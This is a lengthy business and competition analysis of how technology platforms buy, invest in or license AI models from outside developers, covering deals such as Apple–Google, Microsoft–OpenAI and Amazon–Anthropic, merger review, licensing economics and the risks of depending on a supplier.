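The data firm Databricks agreed in June 2023 to buy MosaicML for about $1.3 billion, including payments to retain staff. That was roughly $20 million for each of some 60 employees. The purchase fits the theory of Xu and colleagues in some ways, since MosaicML's tools let companies train models on their own data, which was often already stored in Databricks.

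Databricks's purchase of MosaicML led to DBRX, an open-weight model released in March 2024. It cost about $10 million to train and compared well with other open models of the time, but larger developers soon overtook it. By the end of 2025, Databricks had signed agreements worth about $100 million each with Anthropic and OpenAI to give its customers access to their models. Naveen Rao, a co-founder of MosaicML, left Databricks in September 2025.

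The acquisition still gave Databricks training software and researchers who could judge and adapt other companies' models, which is the absorptive capacity that Cohen and Levinthal described. But Databricks still had to buy frontier models, a need that a platform owner facing a dominant outside model would hope to remove by owning a developer. Databricks also didn't limit itself to its own model, whereas the merged company in Xu and colleagues' main calculation must.

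Apple considered buying an AI company but held back. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Apple executives had discussed bidding for Perplexity, which makes a search engine that answers questions in full sentences. The Information reported in August that they had also discussed buying Mistral, the French model developer. According to that report, Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services, was the strongest supporter of a purchase, while Craig Federighi thought Apple could build what it needed. Neither report described an offer, and Perplexity said it knew of no talks about a sale.

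Perplexity depended heavily on other developers' models, so buying it would have given Apple a search product and a team but no frontier model. The purchase looked like a way to prepare for losing Google's payments for default search placement, which a court was then considering banning. At its $14 billion valuation at the time, Perplexity would have cost less than one year of those payments.

Mistral trained its own models, and Apple could have kept and modified them after buying the company. But they weren't the strongest available, and Apple's largest purchase until then had been the headphone maker Beats, for $3 billion. In January 2026 Apple instead announced its agreement with Google.

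### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon's holding in Anthropic is one of the largest minority stakes in a model developer, and its terms are unusually public.

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and the end of 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. In the second quarter of 2026 it invested another $10 billion in nonvoting preferred stock. EconoTimes takes these figures from Amazon's filing, which also lists $15 billion that Amazon could still provide under a financing arrangement.

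Anthropic promised much more in return. In April 2026, the companies announced the new cloud agreement, which Anthropic said would secure it up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. Amazon said the commitment covered current and future generations of Trainium, its own AI chip. Anthropic also works with Amazon on the chip's design.

For each dollar it had invested by June 2026, Amazon had a promise of about six dollars in cloud spending, but it must first build the data centers. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, five gigawatts would cost $190 billion, well above the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic has promised. Amazon's own chips should lower the cost, but it is still betting that Anthropic will spend more than the minimum or that someone else will want the capacity. OpenAI, another large customer, has agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity from Amazon.

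Amazon's investment in Anthropic has done very well. Amazon (2025) reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake for the third quarter of 2025 alone, more than it had invested by then. The gain was an increase in the value of the stake, not cash.

The stake did less for Amazon's products. Anthropic's models run on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers several developers' models, and Reuters reported in 2024 that Amazon had turned to Claude for its new version of Alexa. But Amazon could have had both without the stake by paying for access, as other companies do. Its Anthropic shares carry no votes, and Anthropic sells Claude to Microsoft for Copilot. Microsoft and Google also bought nonvoting Anthropic shares in November 2026, in a private sale alongside the public offering.

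A minority stake gives a platform owner little protection against a higher price. If Amazon owned a tenth of Anthropic and Anthropic charged it an extra $1 billion, Amazon's share of the extra profit would be at most $100 million. A stake is better protection against the risk that a supplier's success makes it richer and more powerful than the platform that relied on it, because the platform owner then at least shares in the gain.

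### What partnership contracts can include

Stakes usually come with other agreements, most of them confidential. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission used its legal powers to obtain some of these agreements from the companies. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The reported investments at the time were $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. The report makes no finding about whether anyone broke the law, and many passages don't name the company involved.

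Cloud companies that invested in a developer generally got a claim on its revenue and required it to spend much of the money on their cloud. One cloud company reasoned that this limited its risk, because if the developer failed, the company could use the servers itself or sell their capacity to others. In return, the developers received discounts on computing, some much larger than those the cloud companies advertised.

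Cloud companies' control over developers varied. At least one contract gave the cloud company a right to be consulted. In another case, the developer couldn't release a new model through its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud, or sell a substantially better version directly. Such parity terms protect a platform owner from being left with an older model while the supplier keeps the best one for itself.

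The partnership terms most useful to a company hoping to build its own model gave it technical knowledge. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to a developer's core technology, sometimes with a right to sell products based on it. One partner placed employees inside the other company, which a respondent called the main way technical knowledge moved between them. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. But executives at one of the cloud companies agreed that it made no sense to pay twice by also developing a model internally.

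These contracts were between developers that badly needed computing power and companies that had it to sell. A platform owner without a large cloud business, such as Apple, has less to offer, though it might get some of the same rights in exchange for distribution. The study also includes no documents collected after September 2024. Anthropic now has several large cloud partners and a public listing, so it could probably refuse terms it accepted when it was smaller.

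### How merger review shapes the deals

A company that buys a large American startup normally has to notify the government and wait at least 30 days before closing. A non-exclusive license doesn't count as a purchase of assets under those rules, and job offers need no approval. License-and-hire deals can therefore take effect immediately, which matters because models become outdated within months and a team may split up during a legal review.

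Regulators can still review such a deal afterwards. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the CMA was the first competition authority to take an active interest in Microsoft's deal with Inflection. UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control, and part of a business's activities can count as an enterprise. Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people on an open labor market, since each had chosen to resign and Inflection still owned its products and technology.

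The CMA assessed Microsoft's gains as a whole and found that it couldn't have got the same thing by hiring individuals and buying licenses separately. The team already had shared projects and habits of working together, so it could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The CMA concluded that hiring such a team could be a merger even without a license.

The law also required the companies to be large enough. The CMA found that their combined share of visits to chatbot websites in the UK was above the 25% threshold. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's activities because of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Without ChatGPT, the two companies would probably have fallen short. A platform owner's minority stake in one developer can therefore bring its deal with another under review.

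Microsoft won approval in September 2024, almost six months after it announced the hiring. The CMA found that Pi had very few users, and that rivals didn't see it as a threat and could copy its more sympathetic style of conversation if users came to want it. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger but could not review it because Inflection did so little business in Germany. In the United States, Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg that the agency would look at hiring deals that might be intended to avoid review.

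The CMA also considered minority stakes, asking whether an investor could materially influence the developer's commercial policy. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA found that Google had no such influence over Anthropic, mainly because their computing and distribution agreements weren't exclusive.

The terms that make a deal easier to get past regulators also give a platform owner the least protection. Exclusive rights would keep a model from the owner's competitors, and voting rights would give the owner a say if the supplier changed direction. Amazon has neither in its deal with Anthropic, and Microsoft's license from Inflection was non-exclusive. A platform owner that wants more control over a strong model has to negotiate it in the license.

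## Licensing a model from a rival

Google supplies models to Apple even though Android competes with the iPhone, and OpenAI supplies Microsoft even though ChatGPT competes with Copilot. The companies haven't published either contract, but their announcements and press coverage give a fairly detailed picture of both deals, including terms that the two sides later changed.

### What the two sides have to agree on

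An API customer usually pays per token, so every new feature adds to the bill. This gives a platform owner that offers its assistant for free a reason to hold features back. A flat yearly fee removes that reason, because an extra request costs only the computing needed to answer it, but the platform owner loses money if few people use the product. A share of revenue spreads that risk, but Siri, for example, has no revenue of its own to share.

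Suppose Apple could pay either $1 billion a year or $2 per million tokens. The flat fee is cheaper once Apple processes more than 500 trillion tokens a year. If 500 million people used the assistant, that would be about 2,700 tokens per person per day. An assistant can use that many in a single request if it reads someone's messages before answering. The per-token price includes the cost of computing, but the flat fee may not, in which case Apple would need to process more tokens for the flat fee to be cheaper.

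The contract also specifies where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier handles users' requests and can limit capacity. If it runs on the platform owner's servers, the supplier has to hand over the model's weights, its most valuable secret, and trust the platform owner to protect them. Data clauses limit what the supplier may store, read or train on.

In an exclusivity agreement, the supplier can promise not to sell the model to the platform owner's competitors, or the platform owner can promise not to buy from the supplier's competitors. Either promise costs money because it rules out other business.

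A license also needs clauses on fine-tuning and distillation. A supplier's standard API terms generally forbid customers from training competing models on its outputs, so a platform owner that wants to distill the model has to negotiate permission.

The exit clauses matter most to a customer that has built a product around the model. They set the length of the deal, the notice each side must give, and whether the customer may keep using models it derived from the supplier's. They can also end the deal if a specified event occurs, a provision that caused years of trouble between Microsoft and OpenAI.

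### How Apple chose Google

By mid-2025, Apple had postponed its new Siri and was testing outside models. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to train custom versions of their models for Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp* (2025). Running the models there would have kept users' requests from reaching either company.

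Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, quoted in Gruber (2025), reported that Anthropic's model came out ahead in Apple's internal comparison, but that Google's offer made more sense financially, partly because Apple and Google already had a search deal. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to supply Apple so that it could develop its own devices with Jony Ive, who led the iPhone's original design.

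Reports of Anthropic's price differ. TBPN Digest's *Apple strikes deal with Google to test Gemini-powered Siri* (2025), a talk-show summary and so a weak source, puts it at more than $1.5 billion a year. In January 2026, Gurman said that Anthropic had wanted several billion dollars a year, at a price that doubled annually for three years (MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026)). The reports could both be right if $1.5 billion was the starting price, since payments of $1.5 billion, $3 billion and $6 billion would average $3.5 billion a year. Apple's third payment would then have exceeded the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on computing for research and training in 2025.

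Google asked Apple for about $1 billion a year to license a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025). The model would plan the steps in complicated requests and summarize information for the answers, while Apple's own models would do the rest. Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, so the fee comes to less than $5 per phone.

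Neither Apple nor Google has confirmed the price. PYMNTS's *Apple Considered Anthropic and OpenAI Before Partnering With Google on AI* cites a figure of billions of dollars over the life of the deal, which fits $1 billion a year for several years. The Financial Times reported that the companies structured the deal as a cloud-computing contract, not a license. Such a contract might charge Apple for the computing it uses, in which case the cost would rise as people used Siri more.

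On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration. Their joint statement says that Apple, "after careful evaluation", judged Google's technology to be the most capable foundation for its models (Google). This seems to conflict with the report that Anthropic's model had won the internal test. The statement is weak evidence on this point, because companies rarely announce that they chose the second-best product to save money. Gruber thinks the gap between the two models was small. He compares the choice to one between a Mercedes and a BMW, with Siri at the time at least two generations behind both.

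Apple didn't rely only on Google. Gurman said that Apple "runs on Anthropic" for much of its internal product development, using custom versions of Claude on its own servers. AppleInsider notes that Apple will also have to use other companies' models in countries such as China.

### The five models Apple released

In June 2026 Apple presented five models instead of the single large one Bloomberg had described. Apple calls them the third generation of its foundation models.

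| Model | Where it runs | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Apple devices | Text and understanding images |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's most capable devices | Natural-sounding voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's chips in Private Cloud Compute | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's chips in Private Cloud Compute | Creating and editing pictures |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Multi-step tasks and complex reasoning |

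Google's outputs came in at the refining stage of training, at least for the first four.

Apple still had to do a lot of engineering that no supplier would have done for it. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion weights, too many for a phone's working memory, so Apple keeps them all in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos. When a request arrives, a small part of the model picks the groups of weights that suit the request, and the phone loads only those. Ordinary models of this type choose new groups for every token, but flash storage is too slow for that, so Apple's model chooses at the start of a request and only occasionally chooses again.

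The fifth model required different work because Apple had promised that nobody, including Apple, could read what users sent to its servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company extended that promise to a data center that Google owns. Apple controls the software, and its devices send data only to software Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the machines in the system and publishes the software so outside researchers can inspect it. InfoQ (2026) stresses that Apple's own servers still run in parallel and that the companies haven't disclosed how much capacity Apple gets or what it pays.

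Apple had its own graders compare the models' answers side by side. For general text, they preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of prompts and the 2025 server model on 8.7%, and presumably had no preference on the remaining 26.6%. The smaller phone model, AFM 3 Core, won on 45.6% of prompts and lost on 23.3%. When graders had a preference, they chose AFM 3 Cloud about 88% of the time and AFM 3 Core about 66%.

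These are big improvements on weak predecessors, though the graders worked for Apple. The results don't show how much Google contributed, because Apple had also scaled up its pre-training, changed the design of the server model and lengthened the later stages of training. Apple has not published a comparison of the same models with and without the refining on Gemini's outputs, which would be more informative.

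The most powerful model raised graders' overall satisfaction with text answers by only about 10% over AFM 3 Cloud. Apple's vice president for AI, Amar Subramanya, described its quality as "similar to Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors. The two are compatible because satisfaction with everyday answers has little room to rise and the extra ability shows up mainly on hard tasks.

*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) notes that Apple published no standard benchmark results with the launch. Apple promised a technical report with more evaluations.

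The new Siri reached the public on September 14, 2026, with iOS 27 (AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026)). Gurman had expected a first version in iOS 26.4, in March or April of that year. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, found the underlying models "subpar compared to the competition" for anything harder than a simple question. But he also called Siri "a breath of fresh air" because it comes with the phone, knows the user's personal information and can act inside apps. If he is right, Apple paid for a model good enough to make use of these advantages and didn't need the best one available.

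### "Based on" Gemini or refined on it

Subramanya said in June that Apple had trained four of the five models itself and refined them on Gemini's outputs, which doesn't match the January description of the models as "based on" Gemini. Apple's security team, also in June, was vaguer, writing that the company had used the technologies behind Gemini to build its models.

The wording matters because the two descriptions leave Apple dependent on Google in different ways.

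| | If Apple modified Gemini's weights | If Apple trained the models and refined them on Gemini's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Models already on phones | They would keep working, but Apple might need Google's permission to install them on new phones | They would keep working, and Apple could install them on new phones |
| The next generation | Apple would need newer Gemini weights, or would have to start again on another foundation | Apple would need a strong model to learn from, which another company could supply |
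| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Apple would need a new data center and perhaps a new model | Apple would need a new data center |

Under the first description, Apple could lose a whole generation of models if it lost Google as a supplier. Under the second, its models would probably improve more slowly until it found another supplier. Even then, Apple would be a follower, because a model trained on another company's outputs tends to inherit the weaknesses of that company's models as well as their skills.

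The June account deserves more weight because it is more specific and came from the person responsible for the models. But Subramanya's remark about outputs covered only the first four models. He described the quality of the fifth, which handles the hardest requests, but not its origin. Apple could be independent of Google for summarizing email and still be quite dependent on it for the multi-step tasks that Apple had failed to deliver in 2025.

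The deal may also be temporary. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple wanted to use Google's technology until its own models were powerful enough. The right to distill makes this easier, because each round of training leaves Apple with better models and more experienced staff. Gruber adds that since Google's name doesn't appear in Siri, Apple could change suppliers without explaining anything to its users.

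### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft instead obtained its license by financing the supplier when it was small. The table lists the main changes in the terms.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider |
| September 2020 | Microsoft got an exclusive license to GPT-3 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft made a much larger investment, reportedly $10 billion |
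| January 2025 | OpenAI could buy new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it |
| October 2025 | Microsoft got rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, a stake of about 27%, and permission to develop general AI itself. It lost its right of first refusal on new capacity |
| April 2026 | The license became non-exclusive, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue |

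The early partnership worked because the two companies needed each other. OpenAI relied entirely on Microsoft's cloud to build its models, and Microsoft relied on those models for Copilot, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026).

Under one clause of the license, if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology from then on. The two companies could easily disagree about whether that had happened, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide. Microsoft therefore risked losing access just when the models became most valuable.

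The October 2025 agreement let an independent panel decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and extended Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirms AGI. OpenAI specified that Microsoft keeps the model architecture, weights, and code for running and fine-tuning models under the longer license. So Microsoft can still run and adapt the models, but may lose access to the methods OpenAI uses to make new ones. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's planned consumer devices from Microsoft's rights.

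In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI each made concessions. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud company, including Amazon and Google, though new products still come to Microsoft's Azure cloud first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from the models (Microsoft, 2026).

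*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI will still pay Microsoft 20% of revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total, whether or not anyone declares AGI. If the rate applies to all of OpenAI's revenue, Microsoft will collect $2 billion for every $10 billion of models that OpenAI sells through Amazon, until the total reaches the cap. The payments make the loss of exclusivity much less harmful to Microsoft than it sounds.

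The change also affects Microsoft's reasons for building its own MAI models. Because Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, an extra request to an OpenAI model costs it only the computing. A smaller MAI model can therefore save Microsoft computing costs when it replaces an OpenAI model, and both computing costs and the supplier's fee when it replaces an Anthropic model.

Microsoft's position would be hard to copy. It has the model weights, a license for six more years, a large shareholding, and payments from OpenAI. It got these by investing about $14 billion in the company when few others would, at the risk of getting nothing back. Apple, which came to the market in 2025, got more limited rights but paid far less and risked almost nothing.

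### Why sell to a competitor

The simplest reason for a rival to license its model is the fee. Google has already paid to develop Gemini, so most of what Apple pays is profit, particularly for models that run on Apple's own servers. A license also brings the supplier users it couldn't reach by itself, although it gains less from them if its name stays hidden.

But helping a competitor can cost a firm more than the license fee brings in. In *On the Licensing of Innovations* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro found that in an industry with two firms, one will license a small improvement to the other but keep a large one to itself.

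For example, two phone makers sell similar phones. The price starts at $120 and falls by $1 for each phone they sell between them, and each phone costs $60 to make. One maker develops an assistant that makes a phone worth $15 more to buyers, which has the same effect on profits as cutting the cost of making the phone by $15. Each maker then chooses how many phones to sell, given what the other sells.

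| | Assistant adds $15 per phone | Assistant adds $45 per phone |
|---|---|---|
| Without a license: inventor's profit | $900 | $2,500 |
| Without a license: competitor's profit | $225 | $25 |
| With a license: each maker's profit before the fee | $625 | $1,225 |
| Lowest fee the inventor would accept | $275 | $1,275 |
| Highest fee the competitor would pay | $400 | $1,200 |

With the $15 assistant, any fee between $275 and $400 leaves both makers better off. With the $45 assistant, the inventor has nearly driven its competitor out of the market, and the competitor can't afford a fee that would make up for the profit the inventor would lose by licensing. Katz and Shapiro's result depends on a flat fee. A royalty on each phone would let the inventor collect money while keeping the competitor's sales down.

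The result changes if the competitor can get an equally good assistant from a third company. The inventor then earns $625 whether or not it sells a license, so it gains from any fee above the cost of supplying the assistant. Google was in this position with Apple. Anthropic was ready to supply Claude, so withholding Gemini wouldn't have kept a good model off the iPhone.

On this reasoning, OpenAI gave up fees by refusing to supply Apple, without weakening the iPhone much. OpenAI may have had other reasons for refusing, such as a shortage of researchers or a wish to reach users directly through ChatGPT, which Apple already offered inside Siri. It could also have expected that building a custom model for Apple would reveal too much about its technology to a future competitor in devices.

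Nancy Gallini identified another motive for licensing in *Deterrence by Market Sharing* (1984). A firm with a good technology may license it to a potential competitor so that the competitor has less reason to develop its own, which might be better. The seller gives up some market share now but lowers its risk of losing more later, and the buyer saves its research budget.

Gallini's argument fits the early deal between Microsoft and OpenAI well. Microsoft had a cheap, excellent model and a contract that barred it from pursuing general AI, and it built little of its own until the ban ended. The argument fits Apple's deal with Google less well. Paying Google $1 billion is cheaper than matching a frontier developer's budget. But Google let Apple distill Gemini, which helps Apple build models, and The Information reported that the deal gave Apple much more freedom with the technology than people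 had realized. Letting Apple distill Gemini was an odd concession if Google wanted to discourage Apple from building its own models.

Google may have seen distillation as harmless because Apple's models would always trail the one they learned from. Apple's spending over the next few years will be the best test of Gallini's explanation, which will look better if Apple only refines small models on Gemini's outputs. If Apple instead trains a large model that doesn't need Google, the license will have helped Apple's research rather than prevented it.

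### The search payments and the court

A $1 billion fee for Google's model offsets only 5% of the roughly $20 billion a year that Google pays Apple under their search deal, as Gruber points out. Apple, the platform owner, still receives far more than it pays.

While Apple was choosing a supplier, a court was deciding whether those payments could continue. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department then asked him to ban the payments and force Google to sell its Chrome browser.

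On September 2, 2025, Mehta refused both requests. He reasoned that a ban on payments would badly hurt phone makers and browser companies, and that AI companies had begun to offer real competition to Google. The next day, TBPN Digest described Apple's formal agreement to test Gemini. The companies had surely begun talking before the ruling, but it may have made a second deal with Google look less risky.

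Mehta did restrict how Google may distribute its products, and he included Gemini because he didn't want Google to repeat its search strategy with AI. Under his ruling, Google may pay a phone maker to install or feature the Gemini app, subject to several limits:

- It can't make the Play Store or other Google apps conditional on placing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app.
- It can't make payments for placing one of these products depend on placing another.
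- It can't stop a partner from also offering competing search engines, browsers or AI products.
- It can't secure default placement for more than a year at a time.

Mehta also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. That could eventually make OpenAI or Perplexity a better alternative to Google for Apple's search traffic.

These restrictions cover the distribution of Google's own apps. In the model deal, Apple pays Google for technology that Apple uses under its own name, so the one-year limit doesn't seem to apply. The companies announced a multi-year deal. Apple can use Gemini's outputs to train Siri for several years while it renegotiates the search default every year.

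It is less clear whether Google could offer Apple a cheaper model in return for keeping the search default. The ban on linking payments names apps, and a model that Apple uses to train Siri isn't an app. But a hidden discount would have much the same effect as the linked payments Mehta prohibited, and the Justice Department would probably challenge it. Bloomberg reported that Google's offer made financial sense partly because of the search relationship, but that doesn't show that the companies linked the two prices.

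In early 2026, Google appealed the finding that it broke the law, and the government appealed for stronger remedies. If the government won a ban on payments, Apple would lose far more than it would pay to license any model.

### How low and how high the fee could go

A license fee has to fall between the least the supplier would accept and the most the platform owner would pay. Each side's alternatives set these limits.

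The lowest price Google would accept is the cost of supplying Apple, plus any profit it loses because the iPhone improves, minus any profit the deal protects. The protected profit could be large. In 2020 Google estimated that losing its default position on Apple's devices would cut its net revenue by about $30 billion a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had hoped to replace Google as Apple's search partner, and supplying Siri's model would have been a good first step toward that.

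The most Apple would pay for a license is the price of its best alternative, minus what that alternative's better quality is worth to Apple. In 2025 that alternative was Anthropic, because building a frontier model in-house would have cost Apple billions of dollars a year and taken too long.

The prices in this example come from press reports, and the other numbers are guesses. Suppose supplying Apple costs Google $400 million a year, and a better iPhone costs it another $100 million. Suppose also that the deal lowers the yearly chance of losing the search default by one percentage point, which is worth $300 million. Google would then accept anything above $200 million a year. If Anthropic charged $1.5 billion a year for a better model, and Apple valued that model at $300 million a year more than Google's, Apple would pay Google up to $1.2 billion a year.

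| Assumption | Google's lowest fee | Apple's highest fee | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic asks $1.5 billion a year | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Anthropic's price averages $3.5 billion a year | $0.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Anthropic would settle for $0.6 billion a year | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.25 billion |
| The deal lowers the chance of losing the search default by three points, and Anthropic asks $1.5 billion | –$0.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion |

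The reported $1 billion looks like a good result for Google if Anthropic's price was $1.5 billion, but a bargain for Apple if that price doubled every year. Gruber finds the fee so low that he wonders why Google agreed to it, and suggests Google may have wanted to keep OpenAI and Anthropic away from Apple. In the last row, this motive is strong enough to make Google's lowest acceptable fee negative, meaning Google would rather pay Apple to take its model than see a competitor supply one.

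The third row shows what Apple would have gained if Anthropic had been desperate for the contract. In theory, two suppliers with nearly equal models should bid the price down to roughly their cost of supplying them. Anthropic evidently didn't bid that low. Its sales to businesses were growing fast, so it needed Apple's money less than a startup normally would, and custom work for Apple would have occupied researchers it needed elsewhere.

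Apple turned down a model that had reportedly done better in its own tests, so it must have thought the difference in quality was worth less than the money it saved. At the rejected model's starting price of $1.5 billion, Apple saved $500 million a year, or about $2 for each iPhone sold. At an average price of $3.5 billion, it saved up to $2.5 billion a year, which is a much looser limit on how much it valued the difference.

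## What dependence on an outside supplier risks

Even if a platform owner negotiates a good price for an outside model, it can lose far more than it pays. The supplier may withdraw the model, demand worse terms, change the model in ways that hurt the product, or win over the product's users. A safeguard against one of these risks may not protect against another. For example, a copy of the weights would keep Siri's models running through a contract dispute with Google, but it wouldn't stop iPhone owners from opening the Gemini app instead.

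### Loss of supply

A platform owner loses supply when it can no longer use the model at all. With API access, this can happen in minutes, because the product sends every request to the supplier's servers.

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards,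 and argued that other public models could find the same software flaws without a workaround.

GitHub, Microsoft's service for software developers, added Fable 5 to its coding assistant, Copilot, on the day the model came out. Three days later GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot and apologized, while Anthropic's older models kept working. Some users of Microsoft 365 Copilot were affected too, according to HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026). More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the order, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. The government lifted it on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against a weakness that Amazon researchers had found. GitHub brought Fable 5 back the next day.

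Copilot therefore went 19 days without the model. The damage was modest because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, and hardly any product could have come to depend on it. A company that had spent a year fitting its product to Fable 5 would have had one evening to move to something else.

Building a model in-house gives little protection against an order like this. A platform owner could receive the same letter if it trained an equally capable model or ran its own copy of Anthropic's model. A small model that writes spreadsheet formulas is much less likely to worry the government.

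Suppliers also have ordinary breakdowns. On July 16, a fault at the supplier caused errors for Copilot users of Fable 5 for four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that the error rate averaged 1.4% and peaked at 30.85%, and that users could avoid the problem by choosing another model.

Suppliers can also cut off a customer on purpose. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI moved to buy the coding company, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained in June 2025 of getting less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase then collapsed, after Windsurf had already lost much of its supply.

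OpenAI did something similar to Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. SpaceX also owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated August 28, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access to its models on November 12 and said Cursor would get no future ones. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them by distilling OpenAI's models. IDC points out that nobody has accused Cursor of this, but that its users generate many answers to difficult programming tasks, which would be valuable training data.

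If a platform owner buys a model developer, its other suppliers may treat it as a competitor, as OpenAI treated SpaceX, and it could lose access to better models than the one it bought.

A contract can soften a cut-off by requiring notice. Cursor had 76 days' notice, enough to move a product whose tests were ready. The law offers less help, at least in Europe, where cloud rules protect customers who leave a provider but not those it cuts off (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advised companies to check which models their software calls by name and what the software does when one is missing. This precaution takes little effort and helps with outages as well as disputes.

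### Worse terms

A supplier may keep providing the model but give the platform owner less for its money. The more the owner has invested in that model, the worse the terms it will accept before leaving, as the hold-up argument predicts.

A supplier can raise a customer's costs without changing any price. According to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces, Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. Customers who were happy with Opus 4.8 could keep using it, but their costs would rise if Anthropic retired it and offered only Fable 5.

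A product that takes in 10 billion tokens a day and writes 2 billion would cost about $100,000 a day to run on Opus 4.8 and $200,000 on Fable 5, or an extra $36.5 million a year. Fable 5 would cost the same only if it did the work with half as many tokens. GitHub found in its tests that Fable 5 used fewer tokens than earlier Opus models on long coding tasks, but didn't say how many fewer.

Model versions go out of use quickly. GitHub dropped GPT-5 from Copilot in February 2026 and suggested GPT-5.2 instead. It retired GPT-5.2 from most of Copilot 108 days later and pointed users to GPT-5.5 (GitHub, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, which GitHub also suggested as a replacement in the February round, lasted until September. GitHub usually gave about a month's notice.

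These decisions show how often a company that follows the newest models has to repeat its tests. GitHub made the decisions itself, so they aren't examples of a supplier mistreating a platform owner. GitHub had access to every leading model but still didn't move all its features at once, and it kept GPT-5.2 for code review after dropping it elsewhere. It replaced one older model with MAI Code 1 Flash, which Microsoft owns and can keep for as long as it likes.

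Usage limits can also hurt a product. In the bug report *Cursor Auto-Switches to Composer 2.5 After API Limit Is Reached* (2026), a user described a Fable 5 session of more than 480,000 tokens. When the user reached a spending limit, Cursor switched to its own model, which couldn't hold that much text, and the session history disappeared. This is one person's complaint, but any product that moves users to a model that holds less text partway through a task could have the same fault.

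For ordinary tasks, competition among suppliers is a platform owner's best protection against worse terms. An owner that needs the best model has to rely on its contract, which should at least specify how long each version will remain available.

### Loss of control over behavior, privacy and release dates

The supplier also decides how its model behaves, what happens to users' data and when the next version comes out. The platform owner has to explain the results to its customers, who may not know that another company was involved.

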